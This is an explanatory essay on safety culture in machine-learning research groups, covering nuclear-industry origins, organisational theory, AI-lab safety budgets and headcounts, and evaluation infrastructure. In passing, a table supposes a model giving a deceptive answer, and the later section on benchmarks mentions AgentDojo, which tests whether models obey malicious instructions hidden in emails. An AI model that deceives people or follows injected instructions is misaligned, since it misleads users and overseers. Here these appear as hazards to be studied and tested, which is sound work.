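# Safety culture in machine-learning research groups: what it is, how to build and judge it, and whether it matters

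## What safety culture means, and how the idea reached machine learning

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight a group gives safety against speed, cost and results. Nuclear power experts introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Other hazardous industries took it up, and since about 2022 researchers have applied it to machine learning, the branch of computing in which engineers train programs on data instead of writing out their rules. A machine-learning research group may be a university laboratory, a team inside a company or an entire frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A group's culture shows in small decisions, such as whether a student reports a fault she finds in a safety test the night before a deadline, and how her supervisor responds.

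*Safety Systems and Cultures* (2014), a National Research Council review for American university chemists, places safety culture in the latest of three overlapping periods in safety practice. Engineers began with technical controls on particular hazards. As workplaces grew more complex, accidents could no longer be traced to one simple chain of events, so engineers turned to whole systems of people, tasks and equipment. Safety specialists turned to culture once they accepted that good equipment and procedures are not enough in an organisation that does not support working safely.

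### Chernobyl and the 1991 definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary of the review meeting on Chernobyl and expanded on it in 1988 (IAEA, 1998). Neither text settled the term's meaning, so INSAG clarified it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists usually call INSAG-4. That report defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance".

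INSAG's phrase "characteristics and attitudes" covers two things that managers tend to treat separately. Characteristics are structural: clear lines of responsibility, enough trained staff, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety work and reports to senior management. Attitudes are habits of mind, and INSAG put a questioning attitude first: before starting a task, a person asks what could go wrong, what would follow, and whether she knows enough to proceed. INSAG also named "organizations and individuals" together, which gave both a share of the duty. Management builds the framework and staff respond to it, so a plant with excellent rules still falls short if its staff are indifferent, as does one with conscientious staff whose managers reward only output.

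The demanding part of the definition is "overriding priority". INSAG expected a plant's policy statement to make plain that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. The closing words make this priority less absolute than it sounds, because an issue should get only the attention its significance warrants. A dripping tap warrants less than a faulty control rod. Reactor engineers can use well-established physics to judge significance, and much of the difficulty of applying the definition to machine learning lies in making that judgment.

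The IAEA advisers also predicted that everyone in the nuclear business would respond to their description with "But this is what we do already". So they added practices that an outsider can observe and an appendix of questions for self-examination. They also held that good practices are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically. Later writers call this failure symbolic compliance, which means keeping the documents and rituals of safety without letting them change decisions.

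In 1992 INSAG revised its account of Chernobyl in the light of new Soviet studies. According to the IAEA's summary, the group moved the emphasis from the actions of the operating staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and it also discussed deficiencies in how the Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety. The term "safety culture" had therefore entered the language alongside an account of the accident that put more weight on the control room than the evidence later supported. The concept still applies, since designers, managers and regulators have habits and priorities too, but the revision is a reason not to treat safety culture as a matter of how careful operators are.

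No single definition has become standard since. The agency's director general wrote in IAEA (2002) that the concept had a place in safety discussions across many industries. The National Research Council notes that some critics thought the early nuclear writing focused too narrowly on administrative procedures and individual attitudes. In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that follow from "a collective commitment of leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals". That wording is arguably more useful to a research group than INSAG's because it mentions competing goals, which a research group always has.

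### Culture, climate and Schein's three levels

Safety climate is what members of a group say, at one moment and usually in a survey, about the priority safety gets in practice. Safety culture includes the group's underlying habits and changes more slowly. Suppose a laboratory accidentally publishes a dataset that contains medical records, and a survey two weeks later finds that nearly everyone rates safety as the top priority. The climate has changed, but the laboratory won't know whether its culture has changed until the next conference deadline, when somebody has to decide whether to skip the privacy check. A survey is evidence about a culture, and often the easiest to get, but a group can score well on it and still have bad habits.

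Edgar Schein, a psychologist who pioneered the study of organisational culture, gave an account of it that makes sense of this gap. For Schein, a culture is what a group has learned while solving its problems, has found to work, and therefore teaches to newcomers as the correct way to perceive and think. He distinguished three levels:

- **Behaviours and artefacts**, which any visitor can see. In a group that trains models, one example is a form that a second researcher signs before every large training run.
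- **Beliefs and values** that members state openly, such as a line in the laboratory handbook telling everyone that they may delay a release on safety grounds.
- **Underlying assumptions**, which nobody writes down because nobody thinks to question them. A group might assume, for instance, that a strange result on a safety test points to a bug in the test and not to a fault in the model.

A group with that last assumption can sign every form and still miss their purpose. Caroline Pike, who advises on nuclear safety culture at the IAEA, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture is powerful because it often affects our behaviour without our noticing.

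To uncover an organisation's assumptions, Schein advises looking for conflicts between what people do and what the organisation professes, then finding out what drives the behaviour (quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*). For example, a laboratory's handbook might let anyone delay a release, but nobody has done so in three years. An inquirer who asks why might learn that the last student who held up a paper lost her place as first author. The working assumption in that laboratory is that results come first, despite the rule in the handbook.

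### Reason's five components

Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* reports that James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, said the disaster also turned his attention to the organisational causes of major accidents. His 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* divided safety culture into parts that managers can work on.

His aim was an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know the current state of its technical, human and organisational hazards. In a group that trains models, the team leader could tell you which safety evaluations the current model has failed, which ones nobody has run, and who can copy the model's files. People close to the work hold most of that knowledge, so an informed culture depends on a reporting culture, in which an engineer who notices that a filter on harmful training data silently stopped working last week tells someone.

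A researcher will report a mistake only if she trusts the response. Reason therefore proposed a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but reckless acts still bring sanctions. A researcher could admit that she had mislabeled a test set and keep her standing, but she would lose it if she knowingly switched off a safeguard to finish sooner. INSAG had made much the same distinction in 1991, when it told managers to discipline gross negligence but never in a way that encourages staff to conceal errors.

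In a flexible culture, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. The project leader normally makes the decisions, but if a model starts behaving oddly during training, the engineer who understands the monitoring takes charge until the problem is resolved. The remaining component is a learning culture, in which a group is willing and able to draw the right conclusions and make changes based on them. After a failed run, for example, the group rewrites the launch script instead of just emailing everyone to be more careful.

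### What high-reliability organisations do

Reason worked backwards from accidents, while other researchers studied organisations that have unusually few of them. A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the stock examples. The organisational scholars Kathleen Sutcliffe and Karl Weick identified five principles that these organisations share. The National Research Council reproduces a version written for hospital leaders, and the table adds what each principle might look like in a group that trains models.

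| Principle | Meaning | In a group that trains models |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Members keep asking what they have missed, and they study near misses (events that could have caused harm and did not) | A team catches a corrupted data file an hour into a run, and goes on to ask why the checks before launch let it through |
| Reluctance to simplify | Members distrust easy explanations and expect the system to fail in new ways | Nobody dismisses a deceptive answer from a model as noise until someone has tried to reproduce it |
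| Sensitivity to operations | Staff at every level know what the system is doing now and spot anomalies quickly | Senior researchers read raw model outputs as well as summary scores |
| Deference to expertise | Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever her rank | The junior engineer who built an isolated test environment has the last word on whether it is secure enough for a given model |
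| Resilience | The organisation contains errors and recovers from them | The team has practised halting a run, withdrawing a model and restoring an earlier version |

*Organizational Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an accident at OpenAI that shows why these principles matter in practice. Researchers tidying up code introduced an ordinary bug that flipped the sign of the reward, the score from which the model learns, so training pushed the model away from what they wanted. Overnight, a model meant to write helpful, uplifting text began producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. Sensitivity to operations would have meant having someone watch the outputs, or at least an alarm to wake someone.

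### Perrow's objection: some systems will fail anyway

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any of this can be enough. In *Normal Accidents* he picked out two properties of hazardous technology. A system is complex when its many components interact in ways that nobody can fully anticipate, and tightly coupled when there is little chance to correct an error once it has happened. Where a system has both, small faults combine and spread faster than people can respond, and serious accidents become a normal product of the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the position of certain valves, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. Nobody had been reckless with the tag. Nor can an organisation simply add safeguards until the problem goes away: Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any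 AUC*, point out that redundancy brings coordination and interaction risks of its own. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.)

Defenders of safety culture answer Perrow by pointing to high-reliability organisations, which run complex and hazardous systems and have mostly avoided catastrophe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside concede more to Perrow. They say high-reliability practices are "not a panacea" and accept that accidents will happen, especially with deep learning, whose workings even its builders understand poorly. They want organisations to concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

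The reply is only partly convincing. A long run without disaster does not refute a claim about what will happen eventually. Aircraft carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, so they have experience that a team training a new kind of model lacks. Perrow's argument seems strongest as a limit on what culture can achieve with a given design, but people also choose the design. A training run that engineers can pause and return to a saved copy is loosely coupled, whereas an autonomous program with live access to a payment system is much closer to a tightly coupled system such as a reactor. A group's culture partly determines which of the two it is willing to build, so the objection has less force when applied to the choice of design.

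### Silbey's objection: managers cannot install a culture

Susan Silbey, also a sociologist, objected in 2009 to the way engineers talk about culture, as if managers could install it like an operating system. Kroll and colleagues base their own advice on her warning. They describe culture as a set of norms and meanings shaped by history and unequal power. It affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. Silbey observed that people low in an organisation often hold critical information and cannot persuade their superiors that it is credible or relevant. A course on speaking up does not change that inequality, and it may even do harm if it draws attention to the attitudes of junior staff and away from the people who set the deadlines.

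A defender of safety culture can concede much of this. INSAG expected individual attitudes to depend mainly on the practices that managers institute, not on exhortation, and Schein advised leaders to set concrete goals about specific problems instead of aiming at "culture change". Some interventions also appear to work. After a fatal crash at Portland, Oregon, United Airlines began in 1981 to train cockpit crews in communication and in handling differences of rank. Kroll and colleagues accept that such team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people get past hierarchy, but they add that a junior pilot's override holds only if the airline has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Silbey's objection is therefore a good answer to anyone who promises a safety culture by the next quarter, but a poor one to a manager who settles with her team, before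 a training run starts, which findings will end it.

### How the term entered machine learning

One early application of the idea concerned an automated test car that killed a person in Arizona in 2018. In an article citing the federal investigators' report, the software company Salesforce links the death to an inadequate safety culture.

The idea reached AI safety researchers mainly through Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, then a Yale undergraduate. In 2022 they argued for a programme they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They worried chiefly that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they thought others who shared this worry focused too much on finding technical mechanisms. They argued that safety in other industries had also depended on diffuse factors such as rules, culture and pressure to deliver, and they cited the engineer Nancy Leveson,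 who ranks safety culture as the most important of these to fix. Hendrycks and Woodside saw it as a sign of a deficient culture when machine-learning researchers rolled their eyes at questions about safety. They thought funding clearly defined research tasks was a more promising way to improve that culture than immediately trying to make safety a norm of the field.

The term's meaning shifted as it reached machine learning. In a nuclear plant, safety culture concerns how people handle the hazards they work with. Hendrycks and Woodside used it largely to mean whether a research field takes safety seriously as a subject of study. A laboratory can be strong in one sense and weak in the other. For example, it may publish excellent papers on AI safety but be careless with its own models.

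In 2023, Hendrycks, Woodside and Mantas Mazeika moved back towards the nuclear industry's sense of safety culture. They wrote that in a strong safety culture, members see safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work, leaders are committed to it, and people can discuss risks without fear of retribution. They added a "security mindset" to INSAG's questioning attitude. The term comes from computer security and means thinking like an attacker and planning for the worst case as well as the average one. They also argued that catastrophes happen even where competitive pressure is low, and gave Chernobyl as an example. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the plant was under pressure to produce even though it had no foreign competitor. Kroll and colleagues describe a Politburo that demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and a safety test that was delayed until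 late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas.

In *Safety culture for AI is important* (2023), David Manheim made a different case for putting culture first. He argued that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety, as when carmakers cheat on emissions tests. Audits, standards and risk analysis can help people achieve safety if they do care about it. On this view, culture complements regulation, which would be useless without it.

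Kroll and colleagues draw instead on systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions among components that may each be working correctly. They reject the premise that AI is so new that safety has to start from scratch, and cite earlier work by Hendrycks as one example of it. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" because, they argue, it distracts from failures in real organisations. One of their cases is a model that American health providers used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a proxy for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias.

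Writers who fear quite different things draw on the same sources, including Perrow and Leveson. This is weak evidence that safety culture is a useful idea. It would be stronger if either camp had tested the idea on machine-learning groups instead of borrowing it from other industries.

Kroll and colleagues offer one precedent from software. In site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running, engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. When a service exceeds its budget, delaying new launches becomes acceptable despite the cost. Leaders can often override the rule, but overrides are deliberately made difficult and require a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues argue that the arrangement works because leaders committed themselves beforehand to a long-term interest in reliability.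 However, a company may suffer much less when its model harms a stranger than when its own service goes down.

### How a research group differs from a power plant

A power plant does one thing, within known limits, by written procedure, so INSAG could sensibly ask whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available. Research is open-ended, and a group that trains models often does things for which no procedure exists yet. INSAG did call for more deliberate thought about novel tasks, and for written procedures when those tasks were important to safety, but such tasks are exceptions in a plant.

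Hazards are harder to agree on as well. Specialists from safety engineering, AI research and law met in January 2023 to work out what prevents the field from defining a safe AI system. The resulting paper from the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies predicting how a system will malfunction as the main difficulty. Without some agreement on how a system might malfunction, a group has no common basis for giving hazards "the attention warranted by their significance", and two careful researchers can disagree about whether the same test result matters.

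Turnover is another difference. If culture is what a group teaches its newcomers, as Schein held, then a laboratory whose students leave after a few years has to keep teaching it. Companies also compete hard for AI specialists. Kroll and colleagues see a benefit in this, since leading experts leave firms that they judge to be unserious about safety. That benefits the field, but the firm loses the people most likely to object.

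The last difference, which may matter most, is who gets hurt. A reactor operator or a chemist works beside the hazard, so self-preservation encourages some of the care that would otherwise depend on culture. Harm from a model falls mostly on outsiders, such as the patients whom the health-care model passed over. The most useful pages of the IAEA's INSAG-4 for this situation are the few on research organisations, which are seldom quoted. INSAG-4 asks researchers to identify the limitations of their results and to stay alert for misuse or misinterpretation of their work. It also asks whether a researcher with new information that undermines an earlier safety analysis has a way to report it, and where she can appeal if the first report has no effect.

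Research groups also differ from one another. In a university laboratory, one supervisor sets most of the habits, members have wide discretion over their own work, and hazards spread through published code, data and methods, often with nobody assigned to approve the release. The National Research Council warns that large or loosely structured organisations, and work that leaves individuals much discretion, give ample room for disagreement about how much safety matters. A university department fits both descriptions. An industrial team has a product, a schedule and usually some engineering discipline to build on, such as site reliability engineering. A frontier developer is the closest of the three to a power plant, with costly runs, potentially large hazards and enough staff for separate departments to develop separate cultures. INSAG wanted safety on the agenda at a plant operator's board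 meetings, and a frontier developer can do the same. A laboratory of six people has no board, and the nearest equivalent is the supervisor's response when a student asks to hold back a paper.

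## Telling safety culture apart from budgets and team size

Outsiders rarely see how a supervisor responds to such a request. They can count people and computers much more easily, so public arguments about whether an AI company takes safety seriously often focus on its safety resources, meaning the money, computing time and staff it assigns to safety work. How much outsiders can learn about culture from those figures depends on whether resources and culture are really separate.

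As part of Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside listed safety culture, the safety budget (including computing power) and the size of the safety team as separate factors in 2022. They are three of fourteen factors that influence how hazardous a technology becomes in an organisation's hands. Some of the others are pressures on the organisation: rules and regulations, social pressure, competition, pressure to deliver quickly, and incentives such as rewards for speed or retaliation against whistleblowers. The rest concern safeguards and upkeep: a lack of layered defences, redundancy or fail-safes; cuts to inspection and maintenance; the cost of safety mechanisms; and alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms.

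In their list, "safety culture" has a narrower meaning than usual, because incentives and delivery pressure come under other headings. But how a group behaves under a deadline is some of the best evidence about its culture.

### Finding a hazard and acting on it

Resources and culture should be kept apart because they affect different steps in dealing with a hazard. Let p be the chance that a group finds a given hazard, which depends mostly on resources (people to look and compute to run the tests). Let q be the chance that a finding changes a decision, which depends mostly on culture. The group then deals with a share p × q of hazards. In an invented example, p = 0.4 and q = 0.25, so out of 100 hazards the group finds 40 and acts on 10. Hiring enough people to double p would raise the number it acts on to 20, while tripling q with the same staff would raise it to 30.

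The comparison slightly favors culture, since doubling q would also have given 20. It matters more that, while q stays at 0.25, even a group that found every hazard would act on only 25 in 100. A conscientious group with almost nobody looking for hazards might have p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. It would deal with 9 hazards in 100, nearly the same record, but it should hire testers, whereas the group with plenty of testers should find out why its managers ignore three findings in four.

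In real groups, p and q affect each other. Extra staff may find subtler hazards that are harder to argue for. If the 40 additional findings each had only a 10% chance of changing a decision, doubling p would raise the number of changed decisions from 10 to 14 instead of 20. Extra staff may also raise more false alarms, and alarm fatigue then lowers q for everyone. But resources can also raise q, because managers find it harder to dismiss a result that the team had enough compute to reproduce before launch. Culture also raises p when engineers outside the safety team mention odd things they notice.

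Hendrycks and Woodside expected safety factors to multiply in roughly this way. They warned that focusing only on the most important factor amounts to setting the others to zero. That warning applies to culture too, even though Leveson ranks it highly.

### Budgets as evidence of priorities

One argument against separating safety culture from budgets is that people set budgets, usually by choosing between competing claims, so a budget shows how much weight the group gave safety when safety cost something. Olson (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint also carried. She argues that the real measure of technology companies is where they put their money, however much they brand themselves as safety-focused. INSAG's account of safety culture also covers resources as well as attitudes, since it counted having enough trained staff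 among an organisation's characteristics. Good attitudes achieve little without resources.

For these reasons, a budget is evidence about culture, but the two are not the same. A company may fund a safety team to attract recruits or satisfy a regulator and then ignore what the team finds. A small budget can also reflect a funder's priorities rather than the group's, as when a university laboratory has no safety researcher because no grant would pay for one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has separate measures on resources and on risk culture.

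### Counting safety staff

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell Olson how many of their people work on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

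Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws), who seem out of place in a count of full-time staff. Olson accepts that the analysis probably missed others, because public data gives only a rough approximation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide their own. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the count of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the true number. This objection is reasonable but hard to check. An engineer who builds monitoring for every new model does safety work whatever her job title, but a company can describe almost anyone as contributing to safety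 if nobody asks who is being counted.

These numbers depend heavily on how safety work is defined. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covers technical safety researchers and converts part-time work into full-time equivalents, lists 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Excluding Anthropic's 119, Glass.ai counted 254 people across those two companies and xAI. Hiring between the two counts and the inclusion of xAI's staff explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety work.

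Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of what people achieve. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that gives Anthropic's model Claude its moral guidelines. Olson presents the constitution as a sign of low investment. It could equally show that one person's safety work can have a wide effect when a company is prepared to use it.

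### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

The best-documented dispute over safety resources concerns computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

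OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured, spread over four years, so the pledge would shrink as a share of its total compute as it acquired more chips. If its compute grew tenfold, the full amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, which made it unclear how much of the 20% was for the Superalignment team.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 other members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

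A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had never kept its promise. His half a dozen sources all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but according to these sources senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

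In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). In passages quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

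A share of 1% or 2% would be consistent with the promise if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team long before anyone could check. But Murati's reported answer suggests that nobody was planning a large final allocation. Leike told the New Yorker writers that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, the announcement helped OpenAI keep researchers who cared about safety without changing how it distributed its chips.

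This evidence is limited, partly because Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some of them for fear of losing their jobs or shares, and people who worked on or with a team may see its budget from the team's side. Most teams at an AI company would probably like more chips than they get, so comparing these refusals with how often OpenAI turned down product teams would be better evidence of its priorities than the refusals alone. Kahn does not report that comparison. Superalignment was also only part of OpenAI's safety work, since the company had described the team as an addition to its work on the safety of current models. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted to keep elevating safety work, and according to Kahn they emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

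Some details are more direct evidence about culture than the percentage is. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for the team's compute. They said access got worse after November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman, the staff rebelled, and Altman returned. One source disagreed and said the team had had these problems from the beginning. On either account, the public promise was not enough, and the team needed internal influence to get compute. The refusals can therefore count as evidence about both resources and culture. Leike complained about both, and said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

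A more recent critic, David Robinson, hardly mentioned resources. Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he objected that OpenAI fixed problems only once they emerged. A company could double its safety staff and still work that way.

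OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes saw a possible case for this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Anthropic uses the same idea to defend its headcount. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to object to their own team's plans. An organisation chart doesn't show which effect is larger. It would help to know whether any such researcher has delayed their team's work, and what happened to them afterwards.

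### Anthropic's safety share

Newer figures from Anthropic describe compute it has actually used. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the allocation of compute among other topics. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

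This is much better information than a promise about the next four years, but it covers only one week, and the company chose the week and did the classifying. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company, and a longer series that they had checked would be more informative.

The percentage also depends on which total Anthropic divides by. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. It notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers. If the sample week was typical and the categories match, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of all compute, or roughly $350 million over six months. Both assumptions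 could easily be wrong. Anthropic could publish the actual figure, but its draft prospectus for investors did not disclose what it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The prospectus did acknowledge that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A description of how Anthropic settles those conflicts would help outsiders judge its culture.

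Published papers offer another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports a marked fall in the safety share of Anthropic's published output. It adds that the safety share of all Anthropic's research may not have changed, because the people working on capabilities may have begun to publish more.

### Telling apart two groups with equal resources

Two developers could each assign 4% of their staff and 6% of their research compute to safety, yet differ in whether safety findings change their decisions. To learn whether they do, an outsider has to look at what happened to particular findings and requests. Staffing and compute figures can still help identify problems. A company with nobody looking for hazards will not find many, and a sudden fall in either share, or a large gap between what a company promised and what it allocated, is a good reason to ask questions.

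| What to look at | Safety has real weight | Safety has little weight |
|---|---|---|
| The last ten serious findings | Several changed a model, a schedule or a release, and the reasons for rejecting the others are on file | The team wrote ten reports and the plans stayed the same |
| When testing happens | Results arrive while managers can still change the plan | Results arrive after the company has announced the launch date |
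| A shortage of compute | Safety and product teams both lose some, under a rule they knew beforehand | Safety experiments are the first to go |
| Who notices hazards | Engineers throughout the company report them | Only the safety team reports them |
| The loss of a senior ally | The team keeps its access to compute and to decisions | Managers begin refusing its requests |

A single row can mislead, since a group might reject ten findings because all ten were weak. The observer therefore needs to read the reasons as well as count the outcomes. She should also look for cases where the company gave something up to act on a concern.

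Some such cases are public. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. TechCrunch, which InfoCom cites, linked the pause to a series of security incidents. Anthropic said that its six-week delay to the initial training of new advanced models was unrelated to any incident. Anthropic also says in its public prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and this may be the same delay.

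A pause before anything has gone wrong is stronger evidence that warnings change decisions than a pause after an incident, when a company may have little choice. But a company selling shares has a reason to look careful, so an observer would also want to know who raised the concern, what the company lost by waiting, and whether managers had overruled similar warnings before.

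## Infrastructure: making careful work possible and easy

Safety findings can change a decision only if they arrive before it is made. Researchers who must first write their own tests and struggle to get computing time will often skip the work, even if they care about it. Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, faced a similar problem in another field. He cofounded the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that wants scientists to register their plans in advance and share their data and methods. *Open Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his strategy as a "pyramid of culture change" that makes a better practice first possible, then easy, expected, rewarding and finally required.

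### Nosek's pyramid

The Center for Open Science's *strategy for culture change* gives examples for each level:

1. Possible: the Center maintains the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can register studies and post data.
2. Easy: the site connects to services that researchers already use, such as GitHub, where programmers store code.
3. Expected: journals put badges on papers whose authors share their data, so readers can see that colleagues do it.
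4. Rewarding: some journals accept a paper on the strength of its question and method, before anyone knows the results.
5. Required: journals, funders and universities write the practice into their policies.

The Center holds that success at each level depends on success at the levels below. For example, a journal cannot easily require authors to share data if they have nowhere to put them. The Center also argues that persuasion can make things worse when norms, incentives and policies discourage the behavior being promoted, because people then know what they should do, want to do it, and feel powerless. A talk on the dangers of deceptive models would have much the same effect on a group that has no test for deception and no time to build one.

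Tools alone are not enough. Most scientists already endorsed transparency, and many knew how to practise it, but their careers depended on publishing novel and tidy results. The Center therefore works on norms and rewards as well as software. The order of its levels is a plausible argument from experience, but no one has tested it against a different order. A roadmap from DORA (2019), a campaign to reform how institutions assess research, also starts with infrastructure and adds requirements once a community is ready to support them. The roadmap treats science as a set of disciplines that change separately, so tools that suit psychologists may do little for machine learning.

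### The version for machine learning

In the third essay of Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside drew a pyramid of this kind, which they called speculative. They argued that researchers needed a clear idea of what safety work looks like, and infrastructure to make that work as easy as possible, before safety could become a norm of the field.

Hendrycks and Woodside follow Nosek in putting infrastructure before norms. But Nosek could assume that scientists already shared his values, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside thought machine-learning researchers still had to be convinced by the arguments about risk. They also wanted funding and prizes early on, although Nosek puts rewards fourth, because they believed that top researchers choose problems that interest them and pay little attention to complaints from people who have contributed nothing to the field.

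The largest difference is that Nosek wants every researcher to carry out ordinary studies differently, while Hendrycks and Woodside mostly wanted more researchers to study safety. A prize for a safety benchmark helps draw researchers to the subject, whereas a program that refuses to start an untested training run changes how they do their everyday work. Someone who runs a research group probably needs Nosek's approach more, though she can borrow tools built to promote safety research.

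### Problems, software and computing time

The first thing to build is a way to measure progress on a specific problem. "Safety" is too broad to work on directly, but a researcher can try to reduce how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, offered $250,000 in a competition called SafeBench for new benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test problems with a scoring rule, and gave prizes to eight in 2025. One of them, AgentDojo, tests the email problem and others like it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Another, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking exercises, and American government testers used it on a version of Anthropic's Claude in 2024.

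People can easily read too much into a good benchmark score. Kroll and colleagues list equating benchmarks with safety among the ways AI developers underestimate risk, since a benchmark measures the model and not the setting in which people use it. A small group can pick the hazard that worries it most, choose an existing measure instead of inventing one, and write down before the next run which result would make it stop.

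In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, released Inspect, software for running evaluations that anyone can use or modify for free. A user supplies a set of test cases, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the test and keeps a log that a colleague can read later. It also offers more than 100 ready-made evaluations. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, switched to Inspect from software it had built itself, which is better evidence that Inspect is useful than the number of downloads.

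A hypothetical example shows how much time such software can save. Suppose an evaluation takes 3 working days by hand and a group does 40 training runs a quarter. Testing every run takes 120 person-days, roughly the full working time of two people. If an engineer builds the evaluation into the pipeline (the chain of programs that every run passes through) and each run then needs 2 hours of attention, testing all 40 takes 10 eight-hour days. That saves 2.75 days per run, so even if the building work took 30 days, the group would recover that time by the eleventh run.

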